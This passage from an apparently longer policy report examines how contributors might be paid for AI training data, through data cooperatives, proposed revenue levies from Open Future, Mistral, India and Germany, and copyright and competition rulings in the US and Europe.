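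The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) wants legislators to reject the restructuring unless it restores or improves existing safeguards, and criticises vague terms such as "trusted" data services. Its worry seems reasonable for a marketplace that profits from every sale, but a cooperative that cannot afford two legal entities may need lighter rules to exist.

None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Two parliamentary committees have added new rules on data intermediation to their own draft (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026), and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

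Another part of the package may matter more to cooperatives than the registration rules. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Council's text would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interest". Developers often rely on this ground already, but its legality has been contested. Members of a personal-data cooperative sell their consent. If a developer already holds their data and doesn't need that consent, they can only object after the fact, and the cooperative becomes a way of organising objections. A patients' cooperative would probably lose less than one that pools social media posts, because health records have stricter protection and a developer still has to persuade someone to hand them over.

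### What cooperatives and data unions have done

MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data in an account and choose which studies may use it. Researchers have used it to study pollen allergies and multiple sclerosis. It does not pay people for their data, reasoning that payment might push poorer members to share more than they want to. Its customers are mostly hospitals and universities. MIDATA is decent evidence that thousands of people will join a cooperative to control how others use their records, but it provides no evidence that AI developers will pay for those records.

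Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, had an app that was immediately useful to members because it showed their hourly earnings after expenses, which the platforms do not make easy to see. The cooperative planned to sell combined figures to city transport planners and share the profit, and a San Francisco public agency used the app in a study of drivers' working conditions. City agencies buy a few reports on traffic and pay. A developer training self-driving cars would want video, which an earnings app doesn't collect.

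Swash pays people for browsing data they share through a browser extension. It pays in its own token, which has lost most of its value since its 2021 launch, so users have borne the risk of a falling price as well as the usual uncertainty about what a browsing history is worth. Here too, advertisers are more natural buyers than AI developers.

The Reddit Data DAO is the closest test of whether ordinary people can compete with a platform to license the same data. Vana, a start-up that builds token-based data pools, launched it in 2024. Reddit users asked the company for a copy of their own data, as privacy law allows, uploaded it to the pool and received tokens. About 140,000 people joined, but Reddit has over 100 million daily users, so the pool held the records of well under 1% of them. Google already licenses the whole feed from Reddit. Reddit objected to the project and banned its forum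 from the site. In 2025 Vana and another start-up, Flower AI, trained a small language model called Collective-1 partly on users' pooled messages. This shows that pooled data can be used to train a model, but not that a buyer will pay much for it.

The strongest case of a community controlling its training data uses a licence rather than a cooperative. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser that it says is 92% accurate. It describes itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence allows their use only by projects that respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and return the benefits to Māori.

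The licence has kept other companies from getting those recordings, but it could not stop them from training on Māori speech from other sources. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 1,381 hours of Māori audio from the internet, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its campaign. A company could build a mediocre Māori recogniser without Te Hiku's permission. Te Hiku had better-labelled data and speakers who could tell it when a transcription was wrong, and it got what it mainly wanted, a tool built by Māori for Māori.

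In a similar project, RadicalxChange has worked with the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst and the Serpentine, a London gallery, to write a legal and governance framework for a dataset of British choir recordings. It is also building an intermediary with the OpenMined Foundation that would let news organisations manage developers' permission to train on their articles. Both projects are demonstrations, and neither has reported income for contributors.

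### Data that nobody has copied yet

An obvious objection to data cooperatives is that developers already have most of what a typical member could offer. Ten years of her forum posts are in several web crawls, and a new cooperative cannot take them back. Vincent accepts that an individual has close to zero leverage and that used data is hard to revoke. He suggests a payment for past use, separate from the contracts for future training, but a cooperative would have nothing to trade for it, so the payment would require legislation or a lawsuit.

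Supporters therefore put most of their hope in new data. Vincent and colleagues point to kinds that hardly anyone has collected so far, such as readings from brain implants, high-resolution video, and detailed genetic and health tracking. People can form a cooperative and agree on terms before they collect any of this data, so the cooperative can withhold it from developers that refuse to pay.

A developer that needs new data can hire people to make it instead of going to a cooperative. If a robotics company wants video of people folding laundry, it can pay 500 strangers by the hour and own the result, without member votes or people withdrawing halfway through. A cooperative has a stronger position when few people can provide the data. There may be only 5,000 people in Europe with a given rare disease, and a cooperative with 3,000 of them could offer data that a labour platform could not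 collect by raising its hourly rate. The same is true of speakers of a small language or technicians who maintain one type of turbine, although the technicians would have to check whether their employer owns the records.

When only a small population can supply the data, a cooperative also doesn't need millions of members, which answers the complaint that cooperatives never attract enough. It helps if the members already know one another, which is why Vincent expects many collectives to grow out of unions and professional bodies. A patients' association with a mailing list and a trusted chair, for example, can recruit members much more easily than an app can.

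But free alternatives can still ruin a cooperative's price without anyone intending it. In an example from the Data Leverage Newsletter, a group of writers pools its work and starts negotiating with a developer, while a research group releases a large set of textbooks on the same subjects under an open licence. The price of the writers' data falls towards zero. Vincent calls this "accidental scabbing", after strikebreakers who don't know there is a strike. He does not want to stop the researchers, and says rules that made Wikipedia unlawful would be bad. He proposes a public catalogue of everything that is free to train on, so that people can check it before spending two years producing something a developer can get for nothing. The catalogue would save some wasted effort but wouldn't raise the price of anyone's data.

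Another objection is that members may earn little. Vincent imagines a journalist in 2030 whose collective has licensed the work of 50,000 writers, and describes her share as "not life-changing". The usual reply is that people join for other reasons, as they did at MIDATA and Te Hiku, where contributors wanted better treatments or a living language, and a say over who else could use the records and recordings. A critic could fairly answer that a cooperative that pays nothing is not a route to payment. A cooperative also has to cover its own costs, and without licence income it depends on grants or volunteers. The diabetes cooperative would have to find its $200,000 every year before it could pay any member.

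## The case for free training and the case for a levy

Licences, collecting societies, unions and cooperatives all depend on AI developers being willing to negotiate, and most contributors will never get a reply from one. Some people conclude that training should be free, and others that the law should set a payment so that nobody has to negotiate one.

### Training as reading

Since copyright leaves ideas and techniques free, a novelist who has read 200 detective stories owes their authors nothing when she writes her own. Google relied on this comparison in its 2023 comments to the U.S. Copyright Office. It likened training to reading a book for its facts and ideas, and argued that there would be no copyright question at all if a developer could train without making copies. On this view the copies in the developer's data centre are a technical by-product. Nobody reads them instead of buying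 the book, so they cost the author no sales. (The novelist did presumably buy or borrow her 200 books. The argument does less for a developer that downloaded them from a pirate site.)

Defenders of free training generally accept that an author should be able to sue when a model reproduces a chapter of her book. Biga thinks rules on outputs may protect creators better than rules on training. Output rules are also easier for a court to apply, because a songwriter can play the generated song next to her own but usually can't see what is in a training set.

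But an author can lose customers to a model whose output doesn't copy her work. Suppose a furniture shop used to pay a copywriter €40 for each product description and now gets them from a chatbot. None of the new descriptions resembles hers, so a rule about outputs gives her nothing, even if her old ones helped to train the model. Defenders of free training can reply that a younger copywriter who had studied her work could also have taken the job, and that copyright never protected her from that. That is true, but the younger copywriter would have needed years of practice and could not have worked for every furniture shop in Europe at once. American courts have not settled how much this kind of competition counts against fair use.

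### The cost of asking everyone

OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that nobody could train a leading model without using protected works, because copyright covers nearly every kind of expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. But needing the works is usually a reason to pay for them. Meta made a better argument to the US Copyright Office the same year. It said that developers would have to find millions of rightsholders and would then owe each of them almost nothing, because no single work matters much to a model.

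Biga develops this into a problem that economists call the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can veto the use of a resource that nobody ends up using it. If a project needs permission from 1,000 owners, and each is 99.9% likely to agree, the chance that they all agree is only about 37%. This is a problem for a railway, which has to cross every field on its route. But an AI developer refused by one owner can still train on the work of the other 999, so the damage from a licensing requirement comes mostly from the cost of finding and asking owners, not from their vetoes.

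Licensing costs fall hardest on small developers. A company with €20 billion in revenue could buy €200 million of licences with 1% of that revenue, while a start-up that has raised €50 million could not afford them. Biga warns that legal friction could lock some companies out permanently. He also thinks lawmakers should let profitable products emerge before imposing fees, because fees that ruin the industry would leave creators with nothing to share. A flat fee could have that effect, but a fee set as a share of revenue would cost nothing for a company that has no revenue.

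He also worries that AI companies can move. *Europe's Copyright Trap Stalls AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, contrasts Europe with the United States, Japan and Singapore, whose laws are more generous to developers. It notes that more than half of news publishers already block the main AI crawlers, and that private AI investment in 2024 was over €101 billion in the United States and €18 billion in Europe. Copyright may explain some of that gap, but Japan has had one of the world's most permissive exceptions for years and hasn't attracted anything like American levels of investment.

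CCIA Europe (2026), a trade body that lobbies for technology companies in Brussels, would allow some limits on free training. It wants to keep the EU's mining exception and its opt-out, provided that owners opt out through recognised signals such as robots.txt. It opposes mandatory licensing but accepts voluntary deals. Under these rules, an owner who opts out gets paid only if a developer wants her work enough to negotiate.

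### What the trillion-euro estimates compare

Biga wrote his paper for the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels, and Meta financed the six-month project behind it. His main figures come from what he calls a central scenario, which compares two sets of rules with an opt-in regime, where developers need permission for every work and AI development slows substantially. Compared with that baseline, he estimates that unrestricted mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and the present opt-out would add €942 billion. He describes the €258 billion difference as the price of letting creators reserve their rights.

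Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), which CCIA Europe and Google commissioned, also arrives at €1.2 trillion, but for a different law. It estimates that generative AI will add that much a year, about 8% of GDP, after ten years of adoption under the current rules, opt-out included, and that about €600 billion of it depends on the mining regime. The baselines differ, so the two sets of figures don't strictly contradict each other. But a minister who hears "€1.2 trillion" from both lobbies could easily miss that one is defending the opt-out as enough to achieve the full gain while the other is counting what the opt-out costs.

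A simpler reason to be wary of both estimates is that most of the gain comes from using AI, and a business can use a model regardless of where its developer trained it. A hospital in Lyon can buy an American chatbot whatever the French law on copying. Rules on training would slow adoption in Europe only if they kept good models off the European market or made them much more expensive. However, Project DISCO, CCIA's website, argues that limits on mining raise costs for every European business, from hospitals to farms.

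Biga's main comparison also leaves out a levy. A levy that abolished the opt-out would let developers use more material than they lawfully can now, so by his reasoning it should recover some of the €258 billion. The cost of the fee would have to be subtracted from that gain. If a company passed on a 1.5% levy in full, a €20 subscription would rise by 30 cents.

### Open Future's mechanism

Like Meta, the European think tank Open Future points out that even a licensing market that worked perfectly would not reach most of the content in a training set, because that content includes millions of small sites and forgotten blogs whose owners no developer will ever contact. On 10 November 2026, it published a plan to collect one payment for all the content. It consulted two European developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, among others, while developing the plan.

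A company would owe the levy when it sells access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content. Copying, research and releasing an open-source model would not trigger the levy, but a company that later sold access to the open model would have to pay.

The company then owes a percentage of its EU revenue from model access. An earlier Open Future piece, *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*, explains why the think tank prefers to charge at this point. When a developer copies a web page, nobody knows what the copy will be worth, and its value often becomes clear only once the product is on sale.

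All the money goes into a single EU fund. The larger part goes through collecting societies to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest, a fixed share, goes to those who look after public knowledge, such as libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. At a rate of 1.5%, a developer that earns €300 million from model access in the EU would owe €4.5 million. If the fund gave 30% to the public knowledge group, that group would get €1.35 million and the collecting societies would get €3.15 million.

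Creators could not waive their claim, and only a collecting society could collect it. Otherwise a publisher could add a clause to its standard contract transferring the author's share to itself, and most authors would sign it. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the complaint that licence fees may go to the publisher or label without reaching creators, and these rules are one answer to it.

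In exchange, owners would lose the right to reserve publicly available works from AI training. They could still refuse by putting a work behind a paywall or another access control, and then license it as they do now. That suits a newspaper with subscribers, but a poet who wants anyone to be able to read her website and no AI company to train on it would have to choose between the two.

Open Future has not proposed a rate or the size of the shares. It also doesn't specify where to draw the line for open models, or how to count use when a company doesn't sell access to its model separately, as presumably happens when a search engine builds one into a free service.

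### What owners get for giving up a veto

A levy can pay owners more than licensing, even at a much lower rate, because it covers the whole market. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* compares a levy with GPT-NL, a Dutch model whose makers use nothing without a licence. Owners like that approach because they keep their right to refuse. But an opt-in deal gives them a share of only the willing developer's revenue, and the developers with the most revenue are often the ones that decline to license. For example, a 30% share of a start-up's €1 million is €300,000, while a 1% levy on a market worth €1 billion is €10 million.

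Germany made a similar trade over tape recorders. In the 1950s people began copying music at home, and the collecting society GEMA could not monitor them. It wanted shops to record the identity of anyone who bought a tape recorder, but the Federal Court of Justice refused this in 1964. The Copyright Act of 1965 instead allowed private copying and made manufacturers pay up to 5% of the price of each machine. Makers and importers of phones and computers now owe similar payments, which collecting societies collect and distribute to their members.

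The societies and the industry argue at length over the rates. The societies asked for as much as €36 per smartphone, then settled in 2015 for €6.25 on each phone sold to a consumer, covering sales back to 2008. The levy on a consumer PC was €13.19 under a 2014 agreement. Germans therefore pay the levy when they buy a phone even if they have never copied a song, and composers get paid without knowing who copied what. German policymakers are reconsidering the payment system for uses the law allows without permission. *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Kulturrates* (Schulz and Zimmermann, 2026) is the national arts council's response to a study on reforming the system, commissioned by the justice ministry.

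The home-taping levy is good evidence that a levy can pay for copying that nobody can observe or trace, but weaker evidence about how large or fair an AI levy would be. Home tapers made copies for their own use, and the levy compensated composers for record sales they might have lost. An AI developer sells a product that may compete with the composers themselves, which could justify a much higher payment.

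### Mistral, India and Berlin

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called for a levy in March 2026. In an article that The Living Library reproduces in part, he argues that the opt-out has "proven unworkable in practice". According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, all commercial providers in Europe would pay, including American and Chinese ones, and in return would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators* cites an AFP report that puts the rate at 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue.

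Mistral's fund would invest in new content and support Europe's cultural sectors. A retired illustrator whose drawings are in the training data might get nothing, while a film-maker whose work isn't might get a grant. The fund is closer to an arts subsidy than to payment for training data. Creative Commons goes further and would like a levy to support open information without giving any individual a right to payment.

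India's plan would pay individuals, but only those who had registered their works. In December 2025 a committee of the government department responsible for copyright proposed a mandatory blanket licence for training on all lawfully accessed works. Owners could not opt out, and a new central body would collect royalties linked to developers' revenue, according to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025). The committee had rejected both free mining and voluntary licensing, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, was on the committee but dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out, as Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* explains. The government was expected to follow with a second paper and then an amendment to the Copyright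 Act, but the plan is still a proposal.

Paying only registered owners makes the Indian scheme easier to run but narrower. Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's plan, objects in Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* that projects like Wikipedia would get nothing, even though models are also trained on their text.

The press agency dpa reported on 27 November 2026 that the German government had proposed a different compromise to the European Commission. According to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026), providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work, whether or not anyone can recognise a particular source in it. This would cover the copywriter who lost the furniture shop. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to owners who let developers train on their works for free. Owners who objected would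 continue to negotiate for themselves. KIberblick points out that the societies proposed something similar earlier and would gain a large new income stream to administer. It also raises the question of what counts as competing content, since an advertising slogan clearly could but computer code might not.

| Position | Who sets the price | Can an owner refuse? | What a developer abroad owes | Status |
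|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training with an opt-out (Biga, CCIA Europe) | Nobody, unless the owner opts out and negotiates | Yes, by a machine-readable reservation | Nothing for works without a reservation | EU law since 2019 |
| Open Future | Legislators; no rate yet | Only by restricting access to the work | A share of its EU revenue from model access | Discussion paper |
| Mistral | Legislators; 1.0–1.5% suggested | Not for training on material accessible online | The same share of its revenue from sales in Europe | A company's proposal |
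| India | A government-appointed committee | No | Royalties once it commercialises its model | Working paper |
| Germany | Not announced | Yes, but without a share of the levy | Payment for content generated in the EU | Submission to the European Commission |

Germany and ten other EU member states were pressing for new copyright rules by mid-November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). The Commission plans a package of laws that touches on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, which may or may not include a levy.

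### Setting the rate

If companies earned €10 billion a year from AI models in the EU, Mistral's rate would raise €100 million to €150 million, to be shared among all of Europe's writers, musicians, photographers and film-makers. News Corp alone gets up to about $100 million a year from its licences with OpenAI and Meta. GEMA's 30% rate would raise €3 billion, but only for composers, lyricists and their publishers, and developers could hardly pay every profession at that rate.

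Nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) models an optimal fee and examines how far a fee can differ from it and when a different policy becomes better. Such errors matter because legislators are slow to correct a bad rate. American law set the royalty for putting a song on a record at two cents in 1909 and left it there until 1978. A levy set as a percentage of revenue would at least rise with the industry's revenue, but lobbyists would fight over the percentage, and AI developers can afford more lobbyists than writers can.

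India would leave the rate to a government-appointed committee, according to Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works* (2025). A committee can revise a rate faster than a parliament, but it is also easier for a government to pressure. Free training avoids the question of who sets the rate by making the price of most works zero, but that is also a choice about who should bear the cost.

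### Losing the right to say no

Critics have called Mistral's plan a "get out of jail free card", according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*. For a small, predictable fee, developers could end current lawsuits and block future ones, and publishers would lose their right to bargain. The magazine adds that Mistral would benefit most. Mensch says that companies could still sign licences, but a developer already safe from liability would have much less reason to. It might still pay for paywalled archives or fast access to new articles.

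How much an owner loses under a compulsory levy depends on what her right to refuse was worth. A big publisher can block crawlers, sue, and get a better price, so a low compulsory fee might cost it money. A blogger whose posts are already in several web crawls earns nothing from her right to refuse and would probably be better off with €20 a year. The €20 would not address the objection of a painter who thinks that training on her work is wrong.

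Germany's compromise would let both the publisher and the painter opt out. The owners of the most valuable catalogues would be the most likely to leave, so the levy would mostly pay for works by people with no hope of a licensing deal. That may be fine, since they are the people licensing leaves out. But developers would object to paying the levy and then having to buy separate licences for the best material.

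All these levies are based on published or copyrighted works, so an annotator who signed away the rights to her output, or a patient whose scan trained a diagnostic model, would get nothing for that contribution.

### Developers abroad

Payment for copying is hard to collect from a company that copies in another country. The German justice minister noted that in GEMA's case against Suno, the Munich court applied American law to the training that took place in the United States. European copyright owners can reserve their rights under EU law, but that law may not govern copies made elsewhere, so a developer can lower its bill by choosing where to put its servers.

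Levies on sales avoid this. At a rate of 1.5%, a Californian company that trains in Texas and sells €300 million of model access in Europe would owe Open Future's fund €4.5 million, the same as a company with equal European sales that trained in Paris. Mistral therefore has reason to like the idea, which would remove an advantage that its American competitors have.

Rules of this kind seem easier to defend in law. Szpunar advised that the EU can apply press publishers' rights when a chatbot uses their articles to answer questions, without breaching the principle that copyright stops at the border. His reasoning concerns a different right, and a levy on training would need its own legislation. But it suggests that a rule about what a company offers to people in Europe is legally safer than a rule about what it did outside Europe.

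Collecting the right amount would still be difficult. If a company sells an office suite for €30 a month with a chatbot inside, someone has to decide how much of the €30 pays for the chatbot. The company could price the model at €1 and the word processor at €29, or give the chatbot away and earn its money from advertising. The smartphone levy avoided this problem because customs officers and shops could count phones.

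## What the courts and competition law allow contributors to do

Until a legislature passes a levy, contributors can charge for training only if they can refuse it. Copyright law determines whether a novelist can stop a developer from training on her book, and competition law determines whether she and 1,000 other novelists may refuse together. The answers differ between countries, and some depend on details that have little to do with training, such as whether the developer paid for its copy.

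### Fair use in American courts

Copyright owners have filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies, and Kupferschmid notes that fair use is an issue in most of them. Few have produced a ruling on it.

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over the books it had used to train its model Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He called it "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who learns from books to write something different. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup also let Anthropic buy printed books, scan them and throw away the paper, because each scan replaced a copy it had paid for. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library.

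Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, including Richard Kadrey, but with much less sympathy for the developer. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model could flood the market with competing books even if it never copied a sentence. That theory could help the copywriter who lost the furniture shop's work to a chatbot. The 13 authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of such harm. The ruling binds only them, and the next group of authors can largely see from it what they need to prove.

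Both judges refused to count lost licence fees as harm to a work's market. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. On this view, the deals listed by the Copyright Alliance do not make training unlawful, however many there are.

In February 2025 the judge in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence rejected Ross's fair use defence. Ross, a start-up, had wanted to license Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train its search engine. Thomson Reuters refused, so Ross bought training material that another company had made from Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise points of law (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025). Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes the judge's finding that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", even if Thomson Reuters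 had never used the headnotes that way itself.

According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and Ross had worked around the refusal. The ruling is the best American support so far for a right to withhold, but the case is unusual because Ross trained a search engine that found existing court opinions and competed directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending generative AI cases almost immediately.

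The ruling may not last, either. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright where there are only a few ways to express an idea. Ross has asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

Briefly's *Training Data on Trial* draws one principle from the three trial court rulings of 2025: training is not fair use when it reproduces a work's market function. This fits *Ross*, but the other two judges disagreed on what counts as harm to a market. Chhabria worried about a flood of competing books, while Alsup compared that worry to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

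### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, which works out to roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees and costs.

The $3,100 a book settled the claim still heading for trial, which concerned the pirated copies. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. If Anthropic had bought a $20 copy of each of the 482,000 books, it would have spent about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement, and under Alsup's ruling it would have owed the authors nothing for the training. The $3,100 therefore can't be compared with the $5,000 a title that Microsoft paid HarperCollins for permission to train.

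The sum was so large because American law lets a court award damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work without proof of loss, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the minimum would have been about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, describes the settlement as a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure, but another developer with a similar library could lose far more at trial.

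Under the settlement, Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The settlement covers only the company's past conduct. It gives no licence for future training, and authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their books.

### Class actions as bargaining after the fact

The Bartz case became expensive for Anthropic in July 2025, when Alsup let the three authors represent everyone whose books were in the pirated library and met certain conditions. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim, and a settlement binds all who don't opt out. Anthropic now faced the owners of hundreds of thousands of books instead of three authors, and it agreed to settle the following month.

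A class action settlement is a form of collective bargaining that takes place after the developer has used the work. Like extended collective licensing, it covers people who never joined, but nobody has to set up a society first. The lawyers advance the costs in return for a share of the money, and a judge has to approve the terms. It raises little difficulty under competition law because the members are settling a legal claim, not agreeing on a price for future sales.

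But many contributors don't qualify. The Anthropic settlement pays only for books whose owners had registered them with the U.S. Copyright Office in time, and many foreign authors never register. Class actions also suit claims over piracy better than claims over training. Anthropic downloaded every book in much the same way, so one trial could have dealt with them all. Under Chhabria's theory of market harm, a romance writer and a military historian would need different evidence about different readers, so a judge might refuse to treat them as one class.

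A class action is also a poor way to license future use. In 2008 Google agreed to pay $125 million to settle a lawsuit over its scanning of library books. The settlement would also have let it sell out-of-print books unless their copyright owners opted out. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in 2011. He thought it went far beyond the dispute over scanning and that Congress should decide what happens to books whose copyright owners never come forward. A settlement that licensed future training on the same opt-out terms would probably meet the same objections.

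### Memorised songs and stored pictures

GEMA won both its Munich cases by showing that a model could reproduce its members' songs. In November 2025 the regional court ruled that ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, that storing them in the model's parameters was copying, and that the EU's text and data mining exception did not cover it. Thyagarajan adds in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that simple prompts did not shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI has appealed.

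The Suno ruling of 31 July 2026 concerned six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's prompts gave only each song's title, lyrics and style. GEMA ran identical prompts between four and 176 times and kept the closest matches, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the sound but still contains the song, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains. Another reason Suno could not use the mining exception was that it never had lawful access to the songs, because it had ripped them from YouTube by getting around the site's technical protection.

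The Munich court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States. German law on collecting societies helped to give it jurisdiction, an advantage that a songwriter suing alone would not have had. The court applied American fair use law and decided all four factors in the composers' favour. It distinguished the case from the Anthropic and Meta rulings because Suno's output closely resembled the originals. American judges are free to ignore this reading of their law, and they might not enforce the order's ban on training on the songs in the United States. The judgment is not final, and the court has not yet set damages. Still, about two weeks after the judgment, Suno announced a licence with the German music company BMG.

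These rulings help most with famous songs. A model tends to memorise material that appears many times in its training data, and "Daddy Cool" appears widely online. A songwriter with 150 obscure tracks may be unable to get Suno to reproduce any of them, in which case the Munich reasoning about memorisation doesn't help her. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its general counsel says research suggests the known cases are "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but each owner still needs evidence about her own work.

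A British judge reached the opposite conclusion about a different model. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument, finding that the model did not store Getty's pictures, and upheld only a narrow trademark claim over generated images bearing Getty's watermarks. Getty has taken the copyright point to the Court of Appeal. As the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests, the appeal will leave much unresolved, including the claim that Getty dropped.

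British law has no general exception for commercial text and data mining, so a developer that trains in Britain without a licence takes a serious legal risk. But unless the Court of Appeal disagrees with the High Court, a British photographer can do little about a developer that trains its model in Texas and sells it in London.

### The EU's Court of Justice

Szpunar's opinion in the Hungarian case suggests what position the EU might reach. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advises the court not to answer the questions about training, on the grounds that no evidence shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He warns that some of his views on those questions are provisional, and the court does not have to follow him.

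His view that the mining exception can cover training copies does not necessarily conflict with the Munich rulings. A developer may be allowed to copy a song to analyse it and still infringe if the model can reproduce the song. If the Court of Justice adopts this view, European owners will have to take a step such as opting out or putting up a paywall to withhold their work from training.

How the developer got its copy has mattered on both sides of the Atlantic. Anthropic won on training and still paid $1.5 billion for piracy, and Suno lost partly because it had bypassed YouTube's protection. Owners who keep their work behind a barrier therefore have a stronger case than those who post it freely. (Chhabria is a partial exception, since Meta had also downloaded pirated books and he did not treat that as decisive.)

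### Why freelancers cannot agree on a price

Competition law treats each freelance illustrator as a separate business. Each may refuse on her own to license a drawing for AI training for less than €50, but if 200 of them agree on that minimum, they are fixing prices. American courts treat this as illegal whether or not the price was fair.

Price-fixing law makes no exception for sympathetic sellers. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, whom the city paid to defend poor people, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal price fixing, although the lawyers were badly paid and faced a single powerful buyer. Illustrators who boycotted a handful of AI developers to raise their fees could expect the same ruling.

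Employees, unlike the lawyers, may act together to raise their pay. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and later law protects strikes and collective agreements from antitrust suits. This is why the Justice Department lost its case against the musicians' recording ban. It is also why the Writers Guild can set minimum pay for screenwriters, who work as employees, while the Authors Guild can lobby and sue for novelists but can't bargain over their fees.

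In the United States, whether people hired to make training data can legally act together over pay depends partly on whether they are employees or independent contractors. If a labour platform engages twenty radiologists as independent contractors and they jointly refuse to work for less than $200 an hour, they may be breaking antitrust law. If the platform employed them, the same refusal would generally be a lawful strike.

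Vincent and colleagues think these legal worries may be the most basic obstacle to bargaining over data.

### How blanket licences became lawful

A collecting society also sets one price for the work of thousands of competitors. The American television network CBS sued the two largest music societies, ASCAP and BMI, arguing that this was price fixing. In BMI v. CBS (1979) the Supreme Court held that courts should weigh a blanket licence's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than condemn it automatically. It reasoned that a blanket licence is a different product from a bundle of separate licences, because it offers immediate access to the whole catalogue, which no songwriter could sell alone. It also mattered that CBS could still license songs directly from each songwriter.

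ASCAP and BMI had already accepted limits. Since 1941 they have operated under consent decrees, which are settlements with the Justice Department that a court enforces. Their members can also license songs directly. The societies must offer a licence to any user who asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. They therefore cannot threaten to withhold their whole repertoire, which would otherwise be their main source of bargaining power.

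The decrees are also poorly suited to AI training. ASCAP's decree limits it to licensing public performances, such as radio play, whereas training involves the right to make copies. ASCAP would need its decree changed before it could sell a training licence like Stim's. A new American body could sell one if it followed the model the Supreme Court accepted, offering a real product and leaving members free to make their own deals. The RSL Collective, whose members may leave any particular licence, seems roughly to follow this model, but no court has tested it.

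European law provides for collecting societies and regulates them. The EU's 2014 directive requires them to act in good faith and to offer licences on objective, non-discriminatory terms. A society that dominates its market can also face a case for abusing its position if it charges too much. But the directive lets societies experiment with new types of online service. The terms they give such a service when it is less than three years old don't set a precedent for other services, so Stim could give Songfox easy terms without having to offer Google the same.

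### What Europe allows the self-employed

European competition law treats freelancers as businesses too, but with more exceptions. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch agreement setting minimum fees for self-employed substitute orchestra musicians could fall outside competition law only if the substitutes were "false self-employed", meaning that their position was comparable to that of employees.

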